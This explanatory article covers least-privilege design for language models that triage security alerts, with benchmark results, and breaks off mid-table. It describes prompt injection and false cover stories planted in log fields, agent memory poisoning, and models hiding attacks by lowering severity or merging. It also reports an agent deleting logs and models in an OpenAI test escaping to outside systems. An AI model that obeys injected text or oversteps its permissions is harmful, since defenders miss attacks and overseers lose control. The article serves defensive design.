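# Least-privilege design for AI components in security operations

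## Alerts, analysts and the principle of least privilege

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Its analysts spend much of their day on alerts, the records that a detection rule or statistical model creates when it finds something suspicious. Most SOCs get more alerts than their analysts can read, and many now use large language models, the kind of software behind chat assistants, to read some of them. Least-privilege design means giving such a model only the authority its task requires and enforcing that limit with ordinary code outside the model. This limits the damage from a wrong answer or one that an attacker has steered.

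### The life of an alert

Suppose someone points a scanning program at a company's public web server. The program requests hundreds of page addresses that may or may not exist to look for a forgotten login page, a technique called directory enumeration. The server answers most of the requests with an error and writes a log line for each, recording the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, the error code and the user agent, a short string that names the visiting program.

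The line then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from across the organisation, keeps them searchable and runs detection rules over them. A rule is a condition, such as many errors from one sender in a short time. Teams often write rules in a shared format named Sigma, and they write them broadly because a narrow rule misses variants of an attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs, which included an attack of this kind, through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. A rule for repeated errors from one source produced 33 of the sampled alerts, all from the attack, while a rule for successful mail logins produced 433, none from the attack.

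Other tools send alerts to the same queue. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers and records which programs start and what they connect to. It can usually also perform containment, which means limiting an attack, for example by isolating a computer from the network. The Hacker News' *FOMO in the SOC* (2026), a promotional piece for automated triage, lists cloud, identity and email tools as further sources of alerts.

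A tier-1 analyst triages the alert first, either closing it as harmless or escalating it to someone with more time and experience. For the web server, the analyst might search for whatever else the same sender did and check whether the company had hired a testing firm to scan the site that week. If it had, the rule correctly flagged the scan, but there was no attack. Tsegai and colleagues call these cases, which only local knowledge can settle, "benign triggers." They also note that closing an alert differs from every other outcome because a closed alert may get no further review.

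SOCs automated parts of this routine with playbooks long before language models. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that software runs when an alert meets certain conditions. For example, the software might look up the sender on a list of known bad addresses, open a ticket, and block the address. The security vendor SentinelOne, in a company statement in Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, dismisses playbooks as decision trees that break when events don't follow the script. The complaint is fair, though SentinelOne sells the replacement. The rigidity is also useful, because a reviewer can read every branch of a playbook before it runs.

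### Why most alerts are false

A false positive is an alarm about harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. Both errors occur in detection and in triage. If a rule catches an attack but triage then closes the alert, the false negative comes from triage.

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why false positives dominate even when the detector is good. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in 10 records. So 20 records in a million are intrusive. Write I for an intrusive record and A for an alarm. The quantity an analyst cares about is the probability that an alarm is genuine, which Bayes' theorem gives as

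P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are genuine depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Suppose 20 of about a million records are intrusive. A detector that catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 produces about 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. But if it catches all 20 and its false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, which still sounds excellent, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

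Axelsson said that he had assumed these numbers, not measured them. His argument also holds with other numbers. In a University of Texas at Austin lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is attacks and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of alarms are false. Axelsson also expected operators who see mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms, but his evidence for this was weaker. It came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in intrusion detection.

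When attacks are rare, a verdict of "nothing to worry about" is also nearly always right, however poor the detector, and this matters more for triage. If 1% of the alerts in a queue were attacks, a model that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

More recently, Canale (2026) also concluded that analysts' attention, rather than computing power, limits a security operations team. The preprint, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's infrastructure, with 200 employees producing about 415,000 log events a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Capped at 100 false positives a day, the same rules found 1%. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or machine, and discounted rules that fire constantly, found 63% with about 11 false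 positives a day. These detection figures are best cases, because the simulation assumes that every system logs perfectly.

The running example is an invented SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks. Its analysts can read 200 a day. Detection rules rank the alerts, and the analysts start from the top.

| Position in the ranking | Alerts | From attacks | Outcome without a model |
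|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 200 | 6 | Analysts read them |
| 201 to 1,000 | 800 | 4 | Nobody reads them |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | |

The ranking helps, since 200 alerts picked at random would contain 2 from attacks on average. One attack may raise several alerts, so 4 unread attack alerts need not mean 4 missed attacks. Reading an alert here means giving it a first look, not investigating it. Respondents to the vendor survey in Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026) put an average investigation at about 75 minutes, so investigating 200 alerts would take about 250 hours.

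The example is harsher than what companies report. Prophet's respondents leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, while the share was 55% in a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, cited in IT Pro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Both firms sell automated investigation, and their figures differ by nearly a factor of two, so the figures are a weak basis for planning at any particular SOC.

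### Least privilege and safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to a benign program that can make errors as much as to a malicious one. It also shortens investigations of misused privileges, because fewer programs hold each privilege and need an audit.

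Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the system relies on a list of prohibitions instead, a mistake tends to let in someone who should stay out, and nobody may notice in normal use.

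Triage has the same asymmetry. If a model wrongly escalates an alert, an analyst opens it, finds nothing and can report the error. If the model wrongly closes an alert, no analyst looks at it, and the error is found only if someone later discovers the attack. On this reasoning, alerts should stay open by default, and giving a model permission to close them should require a justification.

The analogy is imperfect because a user who cannot open a file will complain, whereas nobody complains about an alert left open and unread at position 900 in the queue. Leaving an alert open protects the organisation only if someone has time to read it. A model that escalated all 1,000 alerts in the example SOC would comply with the safe default but help no one. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, which seems the right way to treat them here.

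Designers also have to define the job before they can decide which privileges are "necessary to complete the job." A model meant to shrink the queue needs some power to close alerts, but a model meant to find the 4 attack alerts among the 800 that nobody reads needs only the power to raise an alert's priority.

Privileges also come in two sorts, access to information and authority to make decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote mainly about access to stored information, and their glossary distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. A SOC can likewise protect secrets by keeping a model out of payroll records or private mailboxes. But least-privilege triage depends mainly on limiting what the model may decide, such as whether its verdict closes an alert, moves it down the queue or cuts a computer off the network. Restrictions on access do not set those limits. Dropzone, for instance,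 describes its own product as read-only, with no privilege to change anything in the customer's systems. That restriction is sensible, but if analysts open only the alerts that a read-only model reports as serious, the model's verdicts still determine which attacks they miss.

### A component that reads the attacker's text

A detection rule fails the same way every time, and an engineer can work out from its text which events it will miss. A language model's failures cannot be predicted this way. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) attribute this to how the models work. At each step the model receives its instructions together with whatever data its tools have fetched, and produces a likely continuation. Any part of that text can influence the result, and measuring by how much is hard and usually requires access to the model's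 internals. The resulting errors can be ones no engineer would have thought to write into a rule. For example, the models that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search result as a reason to close the alert. Microsoft's head of security said "Agents are unpredictable" in October 2026, while announcing products to control them (The Indian Express, *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*).

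The other peculiarity is that attackers write part of the input. In the web server example, the intruder chose the page addresses and the user agent, which went into the log, then into the alert, and will reach any model that triages it. A detection rule compares the user agent with a pattern, but a language model interprets it as language. Ordinary processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but Kim and colleagues point out that language models have no such separation between instructions and data.

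Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in data that a model will read, in order to change what the model does. It is called indirect because the attacker never addresses the model through its own input box. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the news, and the assistant fetches a web page with a hidden instruction to delete files and obeys it. Against a triage model, the attacker needs only one wrong verdict, which they can seek by putting an instruction to classify the request as harmless in its user-agent string.

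An attacker can also give a cover story instead of an order. A cover story is a plausible but false explanation, such as a user agent with the name of a well-known testing firm and an invented ticket number. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between prompt injection and what they call data injection. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the order but let the cover story through, because the cover story is only false evidence. In Canale's simulation, cover stories led models to close alerts about real attacks.

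Kim and colleagues propose splitting an assistant in two and confining untrusted text to the half with restricted privileges. They built this defence for personal assistants, which handle both trusted and untrusted material. A triage model should have restricted privileges from the start, because an outsider may have written much of the text in every alert.

### How much authority models have in late 2026

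Nearly all the figures on adoption come from companies that sell the technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey of 534 security and IT leaders by the startup Strike48, covering the second half of 2026. In that survey, 74% said they had deployed AI agents (models that can use tools) in their SOC, compared with 36% in May. The share doubled within months, so the two polls may not have reached comparable people. Prophet's August survey of 250 professionals found 40% using AI in daily SOC work, and Dropzone's November survey found 39% using it in full production. The surveys' questions differ too much to average the results.

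In Strike48's survey, 47% of teams said people carry out their agents' actions or approve them beforehand, 23% said they let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% claimed high or full autonomy for their agents. When asked what they would need before trusting an autonomous agent, 46% of respondents named technical enforcement of its limits, as opposed to instructions to stay within them.

Product announcements show a similar spread. SentinelOne said in August 2026 that its system investigates alerts, reaches verdicts and carries out responses within boundaries the customer sets, and that it handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. Microsoft made an Alert Triage Agent generally available in November, and according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, security teams must still approve high-impact actions.

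Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) describes the clearest case of letting AI close alerts. Stellar Cyber, the vendor, reports that its system reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts in customer trials. The remaining 0.3% is about 415 alerts, and the agreement rate does not distinguish attacks closed by mistake from harmless alerts escalated by mistake. The system closed 64% of the alerts as false positives and escalated 15% to analysts. It filed the other 21% as informational, which the company describes as clearing noise before it reaches a person. The company counts only the 64% as closures, but alerts filed as informational may also go unread.

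## Listing every decision the model can influence

Before limiting a model's authority, a designer has to find out which decisions the model influences. The practical method is to follow one alert from the detection rule to its final status and write down each point where code or a person acts on the model's output. This list is usually longer than the list of actions the model can take directly.

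### Following one alert through a pipeline

Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has described its own security team's pipeline. A detection rule sends each new alert to a workflow, Elastic's version of a playbook. For alerts from sources such as cloud and sign-in services, the workflow runs up to 16 queries to check whether the network address belongs to known company infrastructure, and it closes the alert if any query finds a match. No language model is involved up to this point. The workflow then searches more than 20 data sources for context, such as where the user signed in over the past week, and collects the results in a note. A model reads the note and begins its answer with a fixed-format line giving a verdict (true or false positive), an assessment and a confidence of high or low. If the verdict is false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert. All other alerts become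 cases, which more specialised models investigate before an analyst opens them.

The inventory should record the decision to close the alert as the model's, even though the workflow carries it out. At that step, the workflow checks only a verdict and a stated confidence, both of which the model wrote.

The context note also influences verdicts, though this is easier to miss. It lists recent cases that share details with the alert, gives their outcomes, and flags any earlier false positive for the same alert. An analyst would want this information too, but it lets one wrong outcome become evidence for the next verdict, so any component that can write case outcomes can also influence later closures.

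### What each wrong answer costs

Triage involves some version of the eight decisions below. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood must be measured. The last column adds a question that matters a great deal in triage because many errors go unnoticed.

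| Decision | Cost of a wrong answer | Can someone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | The trace of the attack never reaches whoever judges the alert | Yes, while the logs exist | An analyst who repeats the search |
| Summarise | The analyst judges a harmless story | Yes, by reading the records | An analyst who opens the records |
| Label | The alert goes to the wrong team, or teaches a detector the wrong lesson | Easily for one alert, with difficulty after tuning | Perhaps nobody |
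| Rank | An attack drops below the point where analysts stop reading | Yes, if someone finds it in time | Only someone who samples low-ranked alerts |
| Merge duplicates | A new attack disappears into an old case | Yes, by splitting the case | The case's owner, if the case is still open |
| Close | Nobody investigates the attack | Yes, if someone finds it in time | Usually nobody until the damage shows |
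| Write a rule exception | Every matching alert disappears from then on | For future alerts only; past ones need a search of old logs | Nobody, since no alert exists |
| Contain | An employee or a service loses access | Usually | The person who lost access |

Containment may be the most dangerous decision listed when it affects a critical server, but its errors are also the easiest to notice. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that he would let an agent isolate a single computer with little or no approval, because the effect is limited and easy to reverse. He suggests that a business might accept that one or two percent of these actions are mistakes that someone reverses by hand.

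Slankamenac's trade-off depends on someone noticing the mistakes. People rarely notice wrongly closed alerts, although reopening one takes only a click. He also includes closing obvious false positives and recording the reason among the jobs an agent can do. The recorded reason helps only if someone reviews it.

### Closing an alert without the close button

Several of these decisions can keep an analyst from reading an alert that formally stays open. A model without permission to close alerts may still be able to make all of those, and so close alerts indirectly.

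The clearest example is lowering an alert's severity. In the example SOC, analysts now read 6 attack alerts, and a model that can lower severity could move any of them to position 400 in the queue, where it would stay open and unread. A report that counts closed alerts would not include it. Stellar Cyber's "informational" category can have the same effect.

Merging can hide an alert too. Suppose the model attaches today's alert to a case that an analyst closed last week as a false positive. Nothing new appears in the queue, and the analyst has no reason to reopen the case. An attacker who knows what the SOC tends to dismiss can try to make malicious activity look similar.

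A model's summary can hide an attack even from an analyst who opens the alert. Suppose the model writes that a user signed in from a new city and passed the second-factor check, but omits that the account began forwarding its mail to an outside address four minutes later. The analyst closes the alert, and the log records the closure as a human decision. An attacker who writes part of the record the model summarizes can try to cause such an omission.

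Poor evidence gathering has the same effect. A search of the past hour will miss a forwarding rule that the attacker created yesterday, and the models that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert.

Some decisions stay in effect after the alert that prompted them has been handled. A rule exception is a condition under which a detection rule does not raise an alert, such as when a certain program runs on a certain group of servers. If a model writes an exception that is too broad, the rule raises no alert for any later activity that matches it, and analysts have nothing to reopen.

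Some agents also keep a memory between tasks. A false entry, such as a note that an attacker's address belongs to the company's backup provider, will affect how the agent judges every later alert about that address. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit, lists memory and context poisoning among the risks for AI agents and notes that such poisoning has changed agents' behaviour long after the original interaction.

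Labels can do similar damage when a team uses them to tune detectors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes an imagined SOC whose platform suppresses false positives and continuously refines its picture of normal behaviour. The agency presents this as a benefit, and it can be one. But if the platform learns from its own suppressed alerts, an attack it misjudged becomes an example of normal activity, and the next similar attack may raise no alert.

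Reviewers can find most of these cases by assuming, for each output, that the model gives the worst possible answer, then checking whether an analyst would still see the alert and the evidence of the attack. If not, the model has the authority to close alerts through that output, even if the interface labels it as something else.

### A permission table for a suspicious sign-in

Suppose an accountant receives a phishing email that imitates a trusted sender to steal her password. Twelve minutes later, someone signs in to her account from a country where she has never signed in. The company's identity system, which checks passwords and second factors, raises an alert.

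The table below assigns each decision about this alert to a component. The policy layer, which is ordinary code outside the model, decides which of the model's outputs take effect. The assignment is deliberately strict, and a team could later loosen particular rows.

| Decision | Permitted component | Required evidence | Default on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Policy layer runs a fixed set of queries; the model may request others from a list | 30 days of the account's sign-ins, the second-factor result, new mail-forwarding rules, other recipients of the email | Mark the item "not obtained" and keep the alert open |
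| Summarise | Model drafts; policy layer attaches the records | A record number for each statement | Show the records without a summary |
| Label | Model proposes; analyst confirms | The records that support the label | Mark it "unreviewed" and keep it out of detector tuning |
| Rank | The detection system's risk score sets the position; the model may only raise it | A record that supports the increase | Keep the original position |
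| Merge duplicates | Policy layer | Same account, same sign-in session, and a case that is still open | Leave the alert on its own |
| Close | Analyst | The accountant's confirmation by phone, and no suspicious changes to the account | Keep the alert open |
| Write a rule exception or a "known harmless" memory entry | Detection engineer, with a colleague's approval | A list of past alerts that the entry would have hidden, and an expiry date | Write nothing |
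| Contain | Analyst approves; response system acts | A sign-in that the accountant denies, or a new forwarding rule to an outside address | Take no action and call the on-call analyst |

The evidence column should rely on data the attacker cannot write. The identity system's own record of the sign-in qualifies, but the attacker can write the email's text and set the browser's user agent. The accountant confirms by phone because an intruder in her mailbox could answer an email. Even passing a second-factor check is weak evidence here, since some phishing sites relay the victim's code to the real sign-in page.

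Ordinary code can also check the wrong evidence. Elastic published a query that closes an alert if the alert's network address also had a low-risk sign-in during the previous 24 hours. The published version compares only the address, so a colleague's normal sign-in from the same office network would satisfy it. That may be enough to close an alert about an unfamiliar address, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss one about the accountant's account. A reviewer can at least find this weakness by reading the query.

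The last column covers timeouts, failed queries and answers in the wrong format. Every entry in it leaves the alert open and no lower in the queue than before. Elastic's workflow similarly defaults to opening a case for anything other than a high-confidence false positive. It finds the verdict by checking the model's answer for a piece of text. Such a check should look only at the first line, because the rest of the answer may quote text from the attacker, who could have written a line in the verdict format.

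The containment default is riskier than the others. An open alert does little harm while it waits, but an intruder can do a lot of damage with an account before the on-call analyst wakes up.

Under this table the model closes nothing, so it saves analysts less time than a vendor would promise. But Slankamenac says that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement, and software can still do much of that gathering.

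### Why "never close alerts" is not a permission

Pasting the table into the model's instructions, though the easiest way to apply it, fails as a control. Kim and colleagues explain that instructions and safety training both shift a model's behaviour only probabilistically, and that attackers can get around both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Slankamenac expects an agent to "probably follow" an instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval. If the rule really matters, he says, the agent should not be able to disable those accounts unless the system has a built-in approval step.

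The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to its computers so it can install software updates. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. Carefully worded instructions might have prevented the deletion, but an account without permission to delete logs would have made it impossible.

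The instruction "Never close alerts" also forbids too little. A model that follows it perfectly can still mark an alert as a duplicate, lower its severity or write an exception. The instruction is worth keeping because it reduces the number of forbidden requests the rest of the system must refuse, but a reviewer should ignore it when working out what the model can do.

### Enforcing the table with accounts and status checks

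Enforcement starts with separate service accounts, which are logins for software. Kim and colleagues found that, by default, an agent runs under one identity with access to every tool. A SOC can instead create one account that reads logs for the model, another that the policy layer uses to update the case system, and a third for containment. The agencies similarly recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. The program that runs the model must hold only the reading credentials. If the model can open a file that contains the others, it can use those accounts too.

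The reading account should not be able to write. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool meant to read data that connects to a database using an identity that can also update, insert and delete. The remedy is to restrict that identity's permissions in the database itself. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, where a narrower one would do. For the sign-in alert, that means a function that returns an account's sign-ins for the past 30 days instead of one that accepts free-form queries. Narrow functions make unusual investigations harder, though analysts can still run their own searches.

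Status changes need a finer check than a login provides. Elastic's workflow closes an alert by sending a request with the status field set to "closed". With this kind of request, an account that may set one status can set any of them unless something checks the status field. For the sign-in alert, the case system (or a small program in front of it) should let the policy layer's account add a note and move an alert from "new" to "escalated". It should reject "closed" and any attempt to lower the severity from that account, and accept "duplicate" only when the merge conditions hold.

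The check has to run on every request. The agencies describe systems that decide permissions once at startup and then keep using a stale "allow". In triage, permission to merge an alert into an open case should lapse when an analyst closes that case, but a stale "allow" would still let the merge through. OWASP calls checking every request "complete mediation", which is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles.

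The remaining piece is an append-only log, where software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The policy layer should write it, since the agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs and want a person to review any request to delete them. Each entry should record the model's input and output, the rule the policy layer applied, and what changed. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an intruder acts through a trusted agent, and the audit logs look legitimate. Recording the model's request separately from the policy layer's decision makes such a case easier to investigate. OWASP says logging can limit the damage from excessive agency but does not prevent it.

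These controls apply to commands. They cannot catch a misleading summary, because the model is allowed to write summaries. The permission table therefore requires the original records to be attached and the first set of queries to be fixed in advance.

The controls can also fail if the software that enforces them is flawed. In a July 2026 statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models exploited an unknown flaw in internally hosted software, reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring the models' maximum hacking ability and had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, so the event is weak evidence of how often a triage model would try this. It is still a good reason not to give a triage model a command line or an open network connection.

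### What official and OWASP guidance asks for

OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused the malfunction. It names three root causes. Excessive functionality means the model has tools it does not need. Excessive permissions mean a tool can do more in other systems than the task requires. Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions go ahead without independent approval.

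One of OWASP's examples is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into forwarding sensitive information to the attacker. OWASP suggests preventing this by using a tool that can only read mail, signing in with read-only access, or requiring the user to press send. The equivalent measures in triage are removing the tool that writes exceptions, restricting the query account and having an analyst approve closures.

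Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine also reports that OWASP advises assuming an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly. Bargury is not neutral, because Zenity backs the project.

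OWASP has also taken over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a specification for enforcing such limits. It defines hooks, which are points in an agent platform where outside code can apply a policy while the agent runs. A hook can enforce only the rules that someone has written, so a team still needs the inventory.

Much of this advice concerns actions that a model takes through tools, so it can miss the risks of a triage model. A model with no tools has no excessive functionality or permissions, yet a workflow may still close alerts based on its verdict. Only the test for excessive autonomy would catch this, and only if the team counts closing an alert as a high-impact action. OWASP's idea of "least agency" fits triage better. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

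The government agencies go further than OWASP in some respects. In their joint guidance, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and an uncertain agent should stop and pass the matter to a person.

The official documents are less clear on whether closing alerts counts as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Closing an alert changes its state, so on a literal reading a person must approve every closure. But the same document describes an imagined SOC that gains confidence in a platform that suppresses false positives, and the scenario doesn't mention approval for each one. A SOC that follows this guidance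 therefore has to decide for itself whether suppressing an alert needs approval, and the row for closing alerts in its permission table is the place to record the decision.

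## Measuring how many attacks a model would close

Whether a model may close alerts should depend on how many attack alerts it would close. Suppose the example SOC lets a model triage all 1,000 of its daily alerts, 10 of which come from attacks, and the model closes 90% of the harmless alerts and 30% of the attack alerts. It closes 891 harmless alerts and 3 attack alerts, so 99.7% of its closures are correct even though it discarded 3 of the 10 attack alerts.

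The 99.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that closed 90% of the queue at random would be correct in 99.0% of its closures.

### What to count

The share of attack alerts that the model closes is A / (A + K), where A is the number of attack alerts it closes and K is the number it leaves open. In the example, this share is 3 / 10. The share of closures that are correct is H / (H + A), where H is the number of harmless alerts the model closes. In the example, this share is 891 / 894. Tsegai and colleagues report both, calling the first the false-negative rate and the second the negative predictive value. The negative predictive value rises whenever more harmless alerts enter the queue, even if the model gets no better at recognising attacks.

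The evaluation should count lost attacks separately from wrongly closed alerts, because one attack can raise several alerts. Suppose the 10 attack alerts come from five attacks, one of which raised six alerts and the others one each. If the model closes three of the six, analysts can still find all five attacks, but if it closes three of the single alerts, three attacks disappear from the queue. The loss rate should be the number of lost attacks divided by the number that the detection rules caught, since triage cannot lose an attack that never raised an alert.

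The number of false positives left per day measures the model's benefit. A daily count is more useful than a percentage because analysts have time for a fixed number of alerts. In the example, they would receive 99 harmless alerts and 7 from attacks, and could read them all. Without the model they reached only 6 attack alerts, so even a model that discards 30% of attack alerts leaves them slightly better off. They would break even if it discarded 40%.

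This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. An open alert can still get attention if the same account triggers another one later, but a closed alert is treated as resolved and, in a pipeline like Elastic's, may become evidence that the next one is harmless too.

A SOC cannot use its own records to count closed attack alerts or lost cases, because nobody knows which closed alerts were attacks. Researchers therefore use recorded or simulated attacks, where they know the origin of every alert.

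### Five ways to organise an investigation

ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of this kind. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 (18%) come from an attack. The model starts with one alert, can search the SIEM with four tools and look up which computer is which, and must then escalate or dismiss the alert. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five arrangements common in work on AI agents.

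| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
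| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Some of these counts are calculated from the rates and totals in the paper. The simplest approach closed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), about 5,000 per alert compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

For each approach, between 86% and 92% of closures were correct. At the same error rates, those figures would rise to between 99.2% and 99.6% in the example SOC, where only 1% of alerts come from attacks. A vendor could then truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its system's closures are correct, even though the system closes seven in ten attack alerts.

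The approaches often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and at least one caught each of the others. A SOC that kept an alert open whenever any of the five escalated it would therefore close only 12% of the attack alerts. It would also read 143 harmless alerts and run five investigations per alert.

The attack alerts are a narrow sample. Directory enumeration accounts for 126 of them and scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software, for 94. Both are reconnaissance from one recorded campaign. Only two alerts concern privilege escalation, where an intruder gains administrator rights, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about the later stages of an attack, when a missed alert does the most harm.

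Two web-server rules also produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew the labels could escalate everything from those rules, close the rest, and beat all five approaches. That shortcut would fail on a live website, where broken links and old bookmarks set off the same rules all day. The concentration of attacks in these two rules does suggest that the model's difficulty was with alerts that look trivial one at a time, such as a single failed page request.

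Lost cases also cannot be measured from one campaign. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of the attack alerts, and an analyst who read a few of them would have known that someone was scanning the server. The 40.4% is a rate per alert, so it does not mean that 40% of attacks would go unseen. The rate also depends heavily on design, since AIDA, a more elaborate design by the same researchers, closed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

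### How the wrong closures came about

An empty search result means only that one search found nothing. For instance, a search for sign-ins from a scanner's address will come back empty because the scanner only requests pages and never signs in. Tsegai and colleagues used the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to measure how often the model closed alerts after such results. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

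Casual testing would easily miss the habit, because investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. If the queue held fewer attacks, an even larger share of these dismissals would be correct.

These figures show an association, and some of the alerts with empty searches may have been harder. One comparison suggests that the empty searches themselves contributed. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records more often. Empty searches are only part of the problem, though, since about two-thirds of all wrong dismissals followed at least one search that returned records.

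Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, the model changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the model retrieved nothing new and only reinterpreted what it already had.

The two kinds of review caused different errors. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65 and would have wasted analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification mostly did the reverse. It closed some 79 alerts it had been about to escalate, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A checking step is therefore not always a safeguard, and a reviewer should ask in which direction it is allowed to change a verdict.

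The model also did little extra work before dismissing an alert, even though nobody may check a dismissal. Depending on the approach, it made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation. In four of the five approaches, fewer of its searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, while Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Some of this gap may arise because most dismissed alerts are harmless and may have less activity around them to find. But none of the five designs required a fuller investigation before a dismissal, so a designer who wants one has to add that requirement.

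### Closing attacks with the evidence on the page

Canale's triage experiment (November 2026) largely removes the search problem because the pipeline gives the model the evidence. A detection method that adds up weak signals raises the alerts. The model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and states its confidence. A "benign" answer with a confidence of 0.7 or higher closes the alert, and no further policy limits what the model may close.

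The experiment covers two simulated days, including a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so that some legitimate activity also looks odd. The first 12 hours teach the detectors what is normal. The remaining 36 hours included 73 attacks, and the detection system caught 39 of them. It raised 114 alerts, of which 65 came from attacks and 49 were false positives. Canale measured how often the model closed attack alerts on the 59 alerts where the events shown to the model included at least one from an attack. It tested two Google models, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

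| Measure | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
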